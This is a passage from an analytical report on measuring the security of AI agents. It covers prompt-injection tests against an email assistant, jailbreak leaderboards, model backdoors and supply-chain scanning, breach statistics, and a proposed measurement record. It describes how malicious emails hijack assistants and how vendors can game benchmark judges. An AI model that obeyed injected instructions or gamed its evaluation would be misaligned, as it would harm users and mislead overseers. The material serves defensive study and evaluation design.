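Defences outside the model also have limits that no test will remove. If a user asks the assistant to read an email and add any meeting in it to the calendar, a stranger's text has to influence what the assistant does. Rules that restrict the assistant's actions also don't stop a malicious email from making it write a false summary that the lawyer then acts on.

Human attackers remain the hardest to replace. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the contest collectively succeeded in all of them. A standard can't easily specify a group of five hundred skilled people, and a second contest would attract different ones. But the strategies they discover can be reused. *Agent Swarms* reports that its automated attacker did better with a database of strategies that it updated as it worked. A standards body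 could add whatever people found each year to a similar database and give it to the official automated attacker.

All of this testing costs money, and the expense has already limited the evidence, as when 40 cases stood in for 420. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST has found that testing defences against unforeseen attacks is often so difficult and slow that researchers do it less rigorously. If a standard required full testing for every product, only a few large vendors might comply.

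The easiest reform is to let test results expire. A certificate could state the test date, the model version, the type of attacker and the attacker's budget, and lapse after six months or whenever the vendor changed the model. This fits NIST's argument that a "one and done" approach to AI security doesn't work. Expiry only helps, though, if the model is retested with new attacks.

### What would settle it

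In the missing experiment, an independent team would run a dozen defences, some inside the model and some outside it, on the same agent and the same cases. The team would test each defence against a published set of attacks, a new set, and an adaptive attacker allowed perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Human attackers would then try to break the defences that had held.

Static tests that exaggerate every product's security can still help a law firm choose between two assistants if they rank the better one higher, though the firm shouldn't believe the percentages. The web-agent benchmark gives a first hint that such rankings may partly hold against an adaptive attacker. For both kinds of agent, the three defences that did best against the fixed pages also did best against the adaptive attacker, though not in the same order. The other defences were so close together, and so bad, that their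 order means little. The fixed pages in this comparison were new to the defences. The old pages, on which several defences had looked nearly perfect, would have helped the firm much less.

The team should also check whether rules outside the model hold up against a skilled attacker with a large budget. If they do, a standard could require them directly and check them by inspection, and attack tests would mostly serve to find gaps in the rules. If they fail as the twelve did, BIML's pessimism about meters will look better founded, at least for products that have to act on strangers' text. The team should repeat the whole exercise after six months, using whatever attacks people have invented by then, to see how long a test result stays valid.

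## Whether good processes, controls and scores go with fewer breaches

Maturity scores, lists of controls and severity scores are worth standardising only if they track the harm that security is meant to prevent, such as the theft of a law firm's contracts. Almost all the evidence on whether they do comes from ordinary computer security, and most of it compares companies rather than products.

If companies with better scores have fewer breaches, the controls may be stopping attacks, or careful companies may score well and have fewer breaches for other reasons. An insurer can use the correlation to set prices in either case. A developer choosing what to build needs to know that the control itself works. So does a regulator who wants to make it compulsory, because a careless company can adopt a required control without becoming more careful.

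### A certificate and 92% fewer claims

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for basic security, launched in 2014. It requires five kinds of technical control against common internet attacks, and smaller organisations can get free insurance with it. In November 2024, Anne W, who runs industry assurance at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance. Feryal Clark, then cybersecurity minister, treated the figure as proof in a speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

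Anne W did not report the number of claims or any adjustment for size or industry. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims in 2022. That comparison is fairer because both groups held the same policy.

But neither figure accounts for who chooses to get certified. The Record noted that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations (under 1%) held a certificate. Those few were probably unusual before they applied. Marl International, which makes LED lighting, told the evaluators that it already met around 90% of the requirements. Kirbys, a Yorkshire law firm, was already improving its security when a director heard about the scheme in a webinar. Current and former certificate holders also rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations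 that had never held one. Most thought they would have put the controls in place anyway, and Pye Tait Consulting concede that such organisations may be more inclined to be secure. If so, the controls may still explain the low claims, but less of the effect is due to certification.

Clark also said that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers if they require those suppliers to be certified. The evaluation, published the same day, provides little support for this claim. Of 315 organisations asked, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, 35% had not, and 57% said it was too difficult to say.

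An older study put the controls' effectiveness at almost 99%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, describes how the study reached that figure. The researchers invented four companies, took a random sample of 200 real software flaws, and found that 137 could affect the companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But the researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly. The study also has the usual weakness of a static test, because real attackers don't choose flaws at random.

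### Which controls go with fewer claims

The same review gathered 18 studies that link controls to incidents or losses in real organisations. One of the most detailed is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. The insurance broker matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. A higher number in the table means a larger reduction in claims.

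| Control | Association with fewer claims |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down what isn't needed) | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, ranked last of the eleven controls tested. Yet in a Microsoft study it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. The review suggests that companies may roll it out inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's large clients face attackers who can get round it. A questionnaire that records only whether a company has the control would not detect either problem. The review concludes that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has it, which undermines any score that just counts controls.

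There are also signs of the careful-company problem. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. A second login step doesn't help anyone restore their files, so companies that had one were probably better prepared in general. Marsh McLennan tested controls one at a time, so its figures can't separate a control's effect from that of general preparedness. The same doubt applies to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which found that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a serious one.

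In a study of web hosting companies, size, measured by the number of addresses and domains each company managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%.

Insurers' own decisions also distort the data. Sezaneh Seymour, of the insurer Coalition, and Daniel Woods, of the University of Edinburgh, presented this research to American insurance regulators in slides included in the NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024). They point out that once an insurer learns that a product is linked to claims, it avoids customers who use the product or makes them add controls. The link then looks weaker in later data, even if the product is as dangerous as before.

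Despite these problems, hardening and fast patching rank near the top in study after study, and there are good technical reasons why they should. For the email assistant, the obvious equivalent of hardening is removing permissions it doesn't need. Patching carries over less well, because a developer can patch the software around the model, but no patch can guarantee that the model will never follow a stranger's instructions.

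### Breached companies buy more security

A simple survey can make security controls look harmful, because companies that attract attackers buy more protection, and so do companies that have just been attacked. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli companies that had answered an official survey in 2020 and 2021. Each additional control a company had, from a list of 20, was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance that it had had to handle an attack in the past year.

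To get round this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a company's incidents only through the number of controls it has. Their variable was whether the company said it had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive. With this method, each additional control went with a chance of an incident that was 4.7 percentage points lower. For the riskiest companies, adopting a full set of six basic controls cut the chance from 80% to 42%.

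That is one of the few attempts to show causation, but the evidence is weak. The standard error Gandal and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from a drop of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. Their outcome measure also counts attempted attacks that a security team had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected companies reported harm.

The choice of instrument is a bigger problem. Gandal and colleagues interpret following the directive as a sign of "vigilance" and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only through the controls they counted. A vigilant company probably also configures its systems better and reacts faster. Among companies with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had followed the directive had an incident, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues think many companies in the second group added their controls after an attack. But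 the gap would also be expected if vigilance mattered more than the controls.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compares organisations' security products before and after ransomware attacks. The researchers matched 102 American organisations that disclosed attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries, and counted how many of the five functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework each had a security product for. In 2018 the averages were almost identical, at 1.54 for the future victims and 1.51 for the others. By 2022 they were 2.42 and 1.93. Because the two groups were so similar before the attacks, the 2022 figures alone would misleadingly suggest that broader coverage attracts ransomware.

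The 2018 figures also give little reason to think that coverage predicts safety. The study wasn't designed to test that, the product database may have gaps, and 204 organisations are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the draft NIST profile for AI is built on the same framework, and a company could improve its coverage under either the framework or the profile by buying one more product.

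No published study seems to link BSIMM scores, or any similar maturity score, to breaches. The nearest evidence concerns investment and certification. Gandal and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals that invested in security before a breach were less likely to have another. They also cite a study of Norwegian grid operators, which found mixed effects from certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

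### Whether assessors agree

A severity score can't track harm if it depends on who calculates it. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 people who use CVSS at work score common types of flaw under version 3.1. The participants disagreed about several metrics, including whether an attack needs a user's help. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% changed their severity rating.

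Each person rated four flaws, so if the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one rating, perhaps only a quarter of all ratings changed. That is still a lot when the same assessor is rating the same flaw. Experience and knowledge of the documentation explained less of the inconsistency than the metrics did, so hiring better assessors might not help much. Among the participants, 85% called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

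The "user's help" metric would be hard to score consistently for the email assistant. If a lawyer asks for a summary of the inbox and the assistant follows instructions in a malicious email there, one assessor could say that the lawyer helped the attack by asking, and another that the lawyer did nothing unusual.

Official scores vary as well. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites a flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database scored at 8.8 and the security company Snyk at 5.5. A company that fixes only flaws scored above 7.0 would fix this one if it used the US database, but not if it used Snyk's.

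The AIVSS test by Aviv and colleagues had much better results. Participants rated only the separate metrics and factors, and the severity bands calculated from any two people's ratings matched 92.3% of the time. The raters used a common rubric and practised on two examples first, which may be the easiest way to improve any scoring scheme. But all the threats concerned one payment protocol, and the percentage isn't corrected for agreement by chance.

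*Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested language models on scoring bug reports whose scores the software's makers had confirmed, and found that the models tended to err in particular directions. Averaging ten runs of a model won't remove an error that all ten share, so a company that uses a model for scoring could mistake agreement between runs for accuracy.

### Whether severe flaws are the ones attackers use

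Attackers exploit only about 5% of published software flaws. Many companies use the CVSS base score as if it predicted which ones, although *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) acknowledges that CVSS isn't meant to do that. EPSS learns from records of past attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days.

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes two ways to judge such a score. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the score flagged for fixing. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited. A score that rates everything as urgent has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. EPSS's developers, in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), found that CVSS misses some of what drives exploitation. In published comparisons, EPSS does better than CVSS on both measures.

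*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports less favorable results for EPSS. It examined 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 of which were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. CVSS scored 12 of the 13 above 7.0, which is 92% coverage. But if, for example, 300 of the other 587 also scored that high, its efficiency would be about 4%. In a larger set of exploited flaws, fewer than 20% had an EPSS score above a 50% chance of exploitation before they were added to the government's list, and 22.4% had no EPSS score by then.

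The 50% mark is a harsh test. A flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation this month is far more urgent than one with a 0.1% chance, and EPSS can rank the two correctly without scoring either above 50%. The missing scores are a more serious limitation, since nobody can look up a score for a flaw that attackers find first.

Nobody could build an EPSS for AI agents yet, because it would need a list of numbered flaws and a record of which ones attackers have used. The email assistant's tendency to follow well-worded instructions from strangers doesn't fit naturally on such a list, because it isn't one flaw with one fix. For the same reason, nobody can check whether the weaknesses AIVSS rates High lead to more harm than those it rates Medium.

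### AI incidents without a denominator

Existing AI incident records are hard to interpret. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared practitioners' votes with the incidents behind the list. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which the paper calls "weak agreement, not confirmation". One person, who had also produced the ranking, decided the correct category for the 1,200 incidents used to calibrate the analysis. In 553 cases that person overruled the consensus of the models that had sorted the incidents, partly because the categories were ambiguous, so even the number of prompt injections is uncertain.

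A proposal from August 2026 could improve the supply of incident data. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others, would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. It would warn affected organisations, look for controls that keep failing, and publish tests and guidance. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report mistakes in confidence. The proposal began as a draft for public comment.

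Near misses would be especially useful, because they show which controls worked. But lawyers may limit what companies share. Seymour and Woods quote an underwriter who said the lawyers running breach investigations passed on so little that insurers often had to rely on instinct.

Even if every incident were reported, calculating breach rates would require the number of systems in use, and the announcement describes no plan to count them. Suppose SAFE received 40 reports of hijacked email assistants that had an approval step and 10 of hijacked assistants that didn't. Those counts alone would make the approval step look dangerous. But if companies were running 4,000 assistants with the step and 200 without it, the hijacking rates would be 1% and 5%, and the step would look very good. Insurers produced much of the best evidence on ordinary security partly because they know how many customers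 they have.

Counting systems isn't enough either, because some attract many more attacks than others:

expected breaches per system = attacks per system × share of attacks that succeed

A law firm's assistant that receives 1,000 malicious emails a year and obeys 0.1% of them can expect one breach a year on average. A florist's assistant that receives 10 and obeys 5% can expect one every two years, although it is fifty times as likely to obey a malicious email. Judged by breach records alone, the florist's assistant would look like the safer product. Attack tests measure only the share of malicious emails that an assistant obeys. Nobody has a good measure of how many it receives, because a company can't count malicious emails that it never recognised.

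### Herley's argument

Some people doubt that better data would help. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. "Secure" means that bad things will never happen, so a year without a breach doesn't prove that a system is secure.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was more interested in what follows for security advice. Nobody can refute the claim "you need this control to be secure", because that would require finding a secure system without the control, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks keep giving reasons to add controls, but no evidence counts as a reason to drop one, so the list only grows. It also has no order of importance. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. With 100 accounts, following it would take as much memorising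 as the first 1,362 digits of π. If he is right, it will be much easier to add requirements to future versions of AISVS than to remove any of the current 191.

The argument also applies to the weaker claim that a control "improves" security. If companies with the control have as many breaches as those without, its defenders can say that it helps only in an emergency, like a lifeboat, that attackers switched to another route, or that breaches are too rare for a difference to show. Any of these may be true, so no outcome can disprove the claim.

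Herley also suggests stating in advance the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference. No evidence could disprove the statement "An approval step makes an email assistant more secure." A testable version would be "Among assistants that receive at least 100 malicious emails this year, those with an approval step will send fewer contracts to strangers." The insurance comparisons are already testable in this way, because they cover a fixed period and a definite event, and could have shown that certified companies made just as many insurance claims as the others.

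Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, accepts that no guarantee is final but thinks that security claims can improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel, keeps information confidential, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later the Spectre attack got round the proof by measuring tiny differences in timing, which the proof didn't cover. Böhme's remedy is to find such a failure, repair both the system and the method that missed it, and start again. This explains well how to discover that a safeguard isn't enough, but it doesn't answer Herley's complaint about the growing list, because a counterexample of this kind is always a reason to add something.

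*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that correlations backed by technical understanding can reliably guide policy, even without randomised trials. That seems right for patching, because it is clear how an unpatched flaw lets an attacker in. The argument is weaker for a written policy or a governance committee, which could prevent a breach only through a long series of other people's decisions.

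### A trial with email assistants

A vendor with many business customers could test which of the AI measures predicts harm. Independent assessors would score every customer's set-up at the start: the AISVS requirements it meets, a maturity score for its security programme, the AIVSS scores of its known weaknesses, and its result in an adaptive attack test. After a year, people who hadn't seen the scores would count each customer's incidents. The analysis would compare the scores with the incident counts, adjusting for size, industry and the number of attacks.

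To find out whether a control causes the difference, the vendor would also have to assign it at random. It could switch on a new approval step for a random half of its customers and, a year later, for the rest. Careful and careless firms would then be spread evenly across both groups.

Breaches are rare, so testing whether a control reduces them takes many customers. In a study of email security by the insurer At-Bay, about 0.12% of customers made a claim. If assistants were hijacked at that rate and an approval step halved it, a vendor would need about 39,000 customers with the step and 39,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

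The vendor could get by with far fewer if customers agreed to let testers attack them. The testers would send every firm the same number of new malicious emails over the year, each meant to steal a decoy contract planted in the firm's files, and count how many succeeded. The number of attacks would then be known, and successes would be common enough to compare. Real criminals might behave differently, so the vendor should also record real incidents and check whether the firms that lost the most decoys were the ones criminals stole from.

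## What a measurement framework has to record

The vendor's trial would fail if each assessor recorded different facts. One might note the model's version but omit the assistant's permissions, while another might count successful emails without recording who wrote them. A usable record needs eleven items, and omitting any of them can lead a buyer or developer to a wrong decision.

Several groups have tried to specify what a measurement should contain, though none of their lists has all eleven. The most general is NIST's SP 800-55, *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), which isn't about AI. The guide has a template with twelve fields, including a measure's goal, scope, formula, target, date and data source. It also distinguishes measuring from ranking, and defines a measurement as producing a number that keeps its meaning outside the assessment,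 such as "14 emails out of 200". An AIVSS score of 7.2 or a pass at AISVS Level 2 would not be a measurement by this definition, because each only gives a place in an order.

The template suits figures such as the share of computers with current patches. It has no field for an attacker or for uncertainty, although the guide suggests confidence intervals elsewhere. It is advice rather than research, and Schroeder and colleagues don't offer a trial as evidence for it.

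### What the tester tested, and where it came from

A record has to identify the system by its model, the software around it, its permissions and its settings, with the version of each. Otherwise a law firm might read a good result for an assistant that can only write drafts, and then buy the version that sends mail by itself.

Many published tests would give the firm little help with this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety, a broad category that includes bias and toxic language as well as jailbreaks. Of these, 68% tested a model on single, isolated exchanges. An email assistant works in several steps, and an attack may need all of them. Yu and colleagues want testers to record more than a label such as "GPT-4", including the date of access, the settings, the exact instructions in the prompt and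 the version of any model used as a judge.

Two team members tried out the classification on ten benchmarks. After that, one person classified each benchmark and another checked it. The team stopped at 210 benchmarks because later batches added no new patterns. This is a sensible way to find the kinds of flaw that exist, but it makes percentages such as the 68% less exact than they look. Yu and colleagues also turned their advice into a checklist and filled it in for one benchmark, AIR 2024. This showed that people can use the checklist, but not that benchmarks meeting it lead to better decisions.

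A measurement framework also has to record where the model and its data came from. Otherwise, a company could install a doctored copy of a well-known model, test it with hundreds of malicious emails, and miss its backdoor because none of the emails contained the word that triggers it.

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe three pilot projects on this problem at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They began with a list of an AI system's components and found that many entries depended on publisher statements that nobody could verify. After applying the list to the laboratory's AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models, they concluded that even a complete list wouldn't show how components might combine to create a weakness. The third pilot produced AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), in which software inspects a model's files and generates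 evidence for 41 fields.

Nathanson and colleagues tried AIRS on a single model, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. AIRS blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code and rejected a file from the model with one altered byte. A probe for contaminated data was much less convincing. In a trial with 30 examples, at a setting meant to produce 5% false alarms, its detection rate was 50% on contaminated data and 27% on a control, where guessing would give about 5%. They recommend such probes for triage, not for deciding whether to accept a model.

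Only eight of the 41 fields are required, and all eight concern the model's identity and packaging. They would help detect changes made to a model after its release, but not a backdoor that the original supplier had trained into it, because the files would still match the supplier's fingerprints. AIRS also doesn't cover agents or tools, and when a company rents out its model over the internet, the buyer has no files to scan. For facts that nobody can obtain, Nathanson and colleagues suggest the entry "Undisclosed by publisher", so that a buyer can at least see what is missing.

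### Who attacked, and how hard

A measurement framework has to record the threat model and the attacker's budget. Otherwise, a firm might rely on a test that assumed a casual attacker with one afternoon when its real opponent is a competitor with months to work.

FRAME, a method for assessing the risk of attacks on ML systems, starts from a particular attacker. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, ask the people who run a system to choose one, such as a customer or an employee, and to answer questions about what that person could see and change. The method then scores each kind of attack out of 10, roughly as

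risk = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

A language model extracted the success rates from experiments published in academic papers. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average.

FRAME was tested on six working systems, including a malware classifier for email. Three experts rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average, but they had already seen its rankings and gave their ratings as a group. A stronger test would have asked each expert to rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's rankings. FRAME covers the threat model well but the attacker's query budget poorly. The experts noticed that its questionnaire didn't ask how many queries an attacker could make, which is an important omission.

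FRAME also overstates the benefit of a defence. Shapira and colleagues update a risk score by multiplying it by the attack's success rate against the defended system, even though the score already includes the old rate. If a defence cuts the rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but the updated score would fall by 70%. The published rates also describe other people's systems, so FRAME is better for choosing what to test than for replacing the test.

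A framework also has to record the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results. If one vendor reports the share of attack emails that succeeded and another reports the share of documents stolen after ten tries each, a buyer could easily pick the weaker product. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting the stopping rule, because a tester who can stop at any time might stop after a lucky run of failed attacks.

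*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) presents a method that fits a curve to results from a small test to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. The evidence comes from one jailbreak benchmark and leaves out the most expensive models. The method also counts parallel attempts, so an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer than predicted.

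A framework should also record whether the attacker adapted to the defense, because a company might otherwise release a filter tested only against old attacks. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 89% of benchmarks used fixed data.

Even with static attacks, the results depend heavily on who selects them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind FAR.AI's ranking of models by the cost of a jailbreak. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques in 1,000 random ways and in 500 ways guided by experts. A combination was "universal" if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable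 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues have published one of the more complete public records. It gives the week of testing, the model versions, confidence intervals and the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models they did not jailbreak, they estimate a minimum cost instead of calling the models secure. But they left adaptive attacks for a later edition, so the minimum applies only to an attacker who uses their static method.

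### What counted as a success, and how certain the result is

If the record doesn't define success, a developer may mistake a change in the counting rule for an improvement in the product. The record should also identify the judge and its error rates, because vendors can exploit a judge. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a vendor can build a publicly available judge model into its product and block every answer that the judge would mark as unsafe. The product then gets a perfect score, even if the judge is often wrong.

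This is one of 57 ways they identified in which a benchmark can mislead its users. They studied 26 benchmarks to list these problems and 196 possible safeguards, then used their own judgement to estimate how serious each problem was and how much each safeguard helped. For example, they gave a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a test as often as they like. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points.

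Five members of the team separately assessed one benchmark to see if they agreed. All five gave the same answer on 117 of the 196 safeguards, and their kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement. A member of the team also helped create MLCommons' AILuminate, the benchmark with the best overall score. Both facts are reasons to use the 57 problems as a checklist and to put less weight on the scores.

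A measurement framework needs a separate entry for uncertainty. Without one, a law firm may pay extra for an assistant that beat its rival by luck. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, which doesn't help a buyer decide whether a result of 7% is really better than one of 11%.

### What a success costs, and what the defence costs

A framework also has to record how much damage a successful attack does. Without that, a developer might spend a month halving the number of spoiled summaries and neglect a rarer attack that steals the whole archive. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail results. Just 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

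Yu and colleagues show how a tester might turn a failure rate into money:

expected yearly loss = failure rate × exposure × loss per failure

Their example is copyright infringement on a platform with 1,000 daily users. They assume that 1% of queries are jailbreak attempts, about 1% of those attempts succeed, and one infringement in 1,000 leads to a legal claim. With over 3 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591, the expected loss is about $10,000 a year.

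They offer this only as an order of magnitude, but it may still be too low. The $31,591 is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, and an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards can pull up. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is more than ten times as high. The exposure term has a different problem in security, because it relies on the share of jailbreaks among past queries, and a thief who finds a weakness will use it as often as possible. For the email assistant, a plain statement of what one successful attack gives the attacker is probably more reliable than a dollar figure.

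The effect of defences on ordinary work gets the least attention in these proposals. The checklist by Yu and colleagues has no entry for it, and Shapira and colleagues leave it to future work, though Schroeder and colleagues list the false alarm rate as a useful indicator. Without this information, a firm may choose the assistant that best resists attack, only for staff to soon turn off the filter because it interferes with their work.

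### Who will act on the result, and when it expires

Two assistants might have the same attack success rate even though only one vendor has someone who reads the logs and can withdraw a faulty update. A firm that sees no evidence of these processes could choose the other vendor and remain exposed for months after a new attack appears. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish measures of implementation, such as the share of systems with a control in place, from measures of effectiveness, so a record can include a vendor's processes without treating them as proof that its assistant resists attacks. Schroeder and colleagues also advise that, where possible, different people should collect and own the data.

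The last item is an expiry date, which prevents a firm from renewing a contract based on a two-year-old test. The template in SP 800-55 includes the date of each measurement, partly so that people can spot expired data, but Schroeder and colleagues don't say how long a security result stays valid.

Many tests probably become unreliable quickly. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on longevity, meaning how well a benchmark's design keeps it reliable over time, and 24 scored 28 or less. They couldn't establish whether the score predicts a test's useful life, because they had only seven benchmarks to compare. The two benchmarks that scored higher, AILuminate and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, keep important material secret. But secrecy becomes less effective with repeated use. Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on ARC-AGI over four years, and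 its makers suspect that entrants had begun to fit their systems to the hidden questions. An expiry rule should therefore consider both a test's age and how often vendors have taken it.

### A complete record for the email assistant

Every entry in this record is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Assistant 4.1 with a rented model, supplier's version of 3 November 2026. Filter on. The assistant can search all mail and send to anyone without approval. |
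| Threat model and budget | A stranger who can email the user, knows how the filter works and has a trial account to practise on. Two weeks and $2,000 for the adaptive test. |
| Success criterion and judge | A confidential document reaches an outside address, according to the mail server's log. No language model judges the result. |
| Attempts and aggregation | Static: 300 emails, one try each. Adaptive: 40 attempts, each at a different document, with up to 25 emails per attempt. An attempt succeeds if any of its emails works. |
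| Whether the attacker adapted | Static test: no, with 0 successes in 300. Adaptive test: yes, with 12 successes in 40 (30%). |
| Uncertainty | Static: below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Adaptive: 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. |
| Cost to normal usefulness | The assistant completed 900 of 1,000 ordinary tasks with the filter off and 864 with it on, or 4% fewer. |
| Damage from a success | One confidential document. The attacker can repeat the attack, and the assistant can reach the whole archive. |
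| Origin of data and model | Supplier known. Training data undisclosed. No model files available to scan. |
| Evidence of process | Outside design review in September 2026. A named engineer reads the logs every week. |
| Expiry | Tests finished on 1 December 2026. The result lapses on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, filter or permissions change. |

A law firm could use this record to decide against letting the assistant send mail unattended. Even at the bottom of the interval, an attacker with this budget would get nearly one in five of the documents they tried for. The decision would be the same at 18%, 30% or 45%, so the firm doesn't need a larger test first. If the vendor had published only the static result, the firm might well have allowed it.

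The vendor can't conclude that adaptation caused the whole difference between the two tests, because the adaptive attacker also had up to 25 emails per document instead of one. The static test can't rule out a success rate of 1% per email. At that rate, and if the emails were independent, 25 of them would succeed about 22% of the time:

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22

That is inside the interval for the adaptive test. The vendor should repeat the static test with 25 emails per document before choosing between a better filter and a limit on emails from one sender.

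The record doesn't justify keeping the filter, either. It shows that the filter reduces completed tasks by 4%, but both tests ran every attack with the filter on, so nobody knows how many documents it protected. To find out, the vendor would have to repeat the adaptive test with the filter off.

Suppose a rival's assistant lost 8 documents out of 40 in the same adaptive test. Its rate of 20% is lower than 30%, but its interval runs from about 11% to 35%, and the gap could easily be chance. The firm would do better to choose between the two assistants by their permissions.

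If the firm makes the vendor restrict the assistant to writing drafts, the 30% figure no longer applies, because the assistant is now a different system. An assessor could check the restriction by inspection, but the firm would still not know how often a malicious email could insert a false sentence into a draft.

To set a premium from this record, an insurer would also need an estimate of how many attacks the firm receives. A buyer couldn't conclude anything about backdoors from it, because the supplier disclosed nothing about its training data and the vendor had no model files to scan.

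### What NIST, OWASP, SANS and CoSAI cover

In the table below, "full" means a finished document calls for the item in enough detail to complete a record like this one. "Part" means the guidance omits something important, leaves the content to each organisation or is still a draft. "None" means the body's main guidance has nothing specific on the item. The grades are judgements, and the AISVS entries on adaptation and usefulness are based on the March 2026 draft.

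| Item | NIST | OWASP | SANS | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Part: scope, in SP 800-55 | Part: AISVS covers only the AI parts | None | Part: Risk Map locates risks in the system |
| Threat model and budget | Part: attacker's goals and knowledge, no budget | Part: threat modelling, no budget | None | Part: risks, no budget |
| Success criterion and judge | Part: draft AI 800-2 | Part: AI Testing Guide | None | None |
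| Attempts and aggregation | Part: draft AI 800-2 | None | None | None |
| Uncertainty | Part: general advice in SP 800-55 | None | None | None |
| Whether the attacker adapted | Part: AI 100-2 warns of stronger attackers | Part: AISVS draft, Level 3 only | None | None |
| Cost to normal usefulness | Part: AI 100-2 advises testing it | Part: false alarms, in AISVS draft | None | None |
| Damage from a success | Part: impact measures in SP 800-55 | Part: AIVSS ranks severity | None | None |
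| Origin of data and model | Part: AI 100-2 describes supply-chain attacks | Part: AISVS chapter on training data | Part: advice on data protection | Part: maturity model for checking origins |
| Evidence of process | Full: AI RMF and SP 800-55 | Full: AISVS | Part: recommendations | Part: who does which task |
| Expiry | Part: date of measurement, in SP 800-55 | None | None | None |

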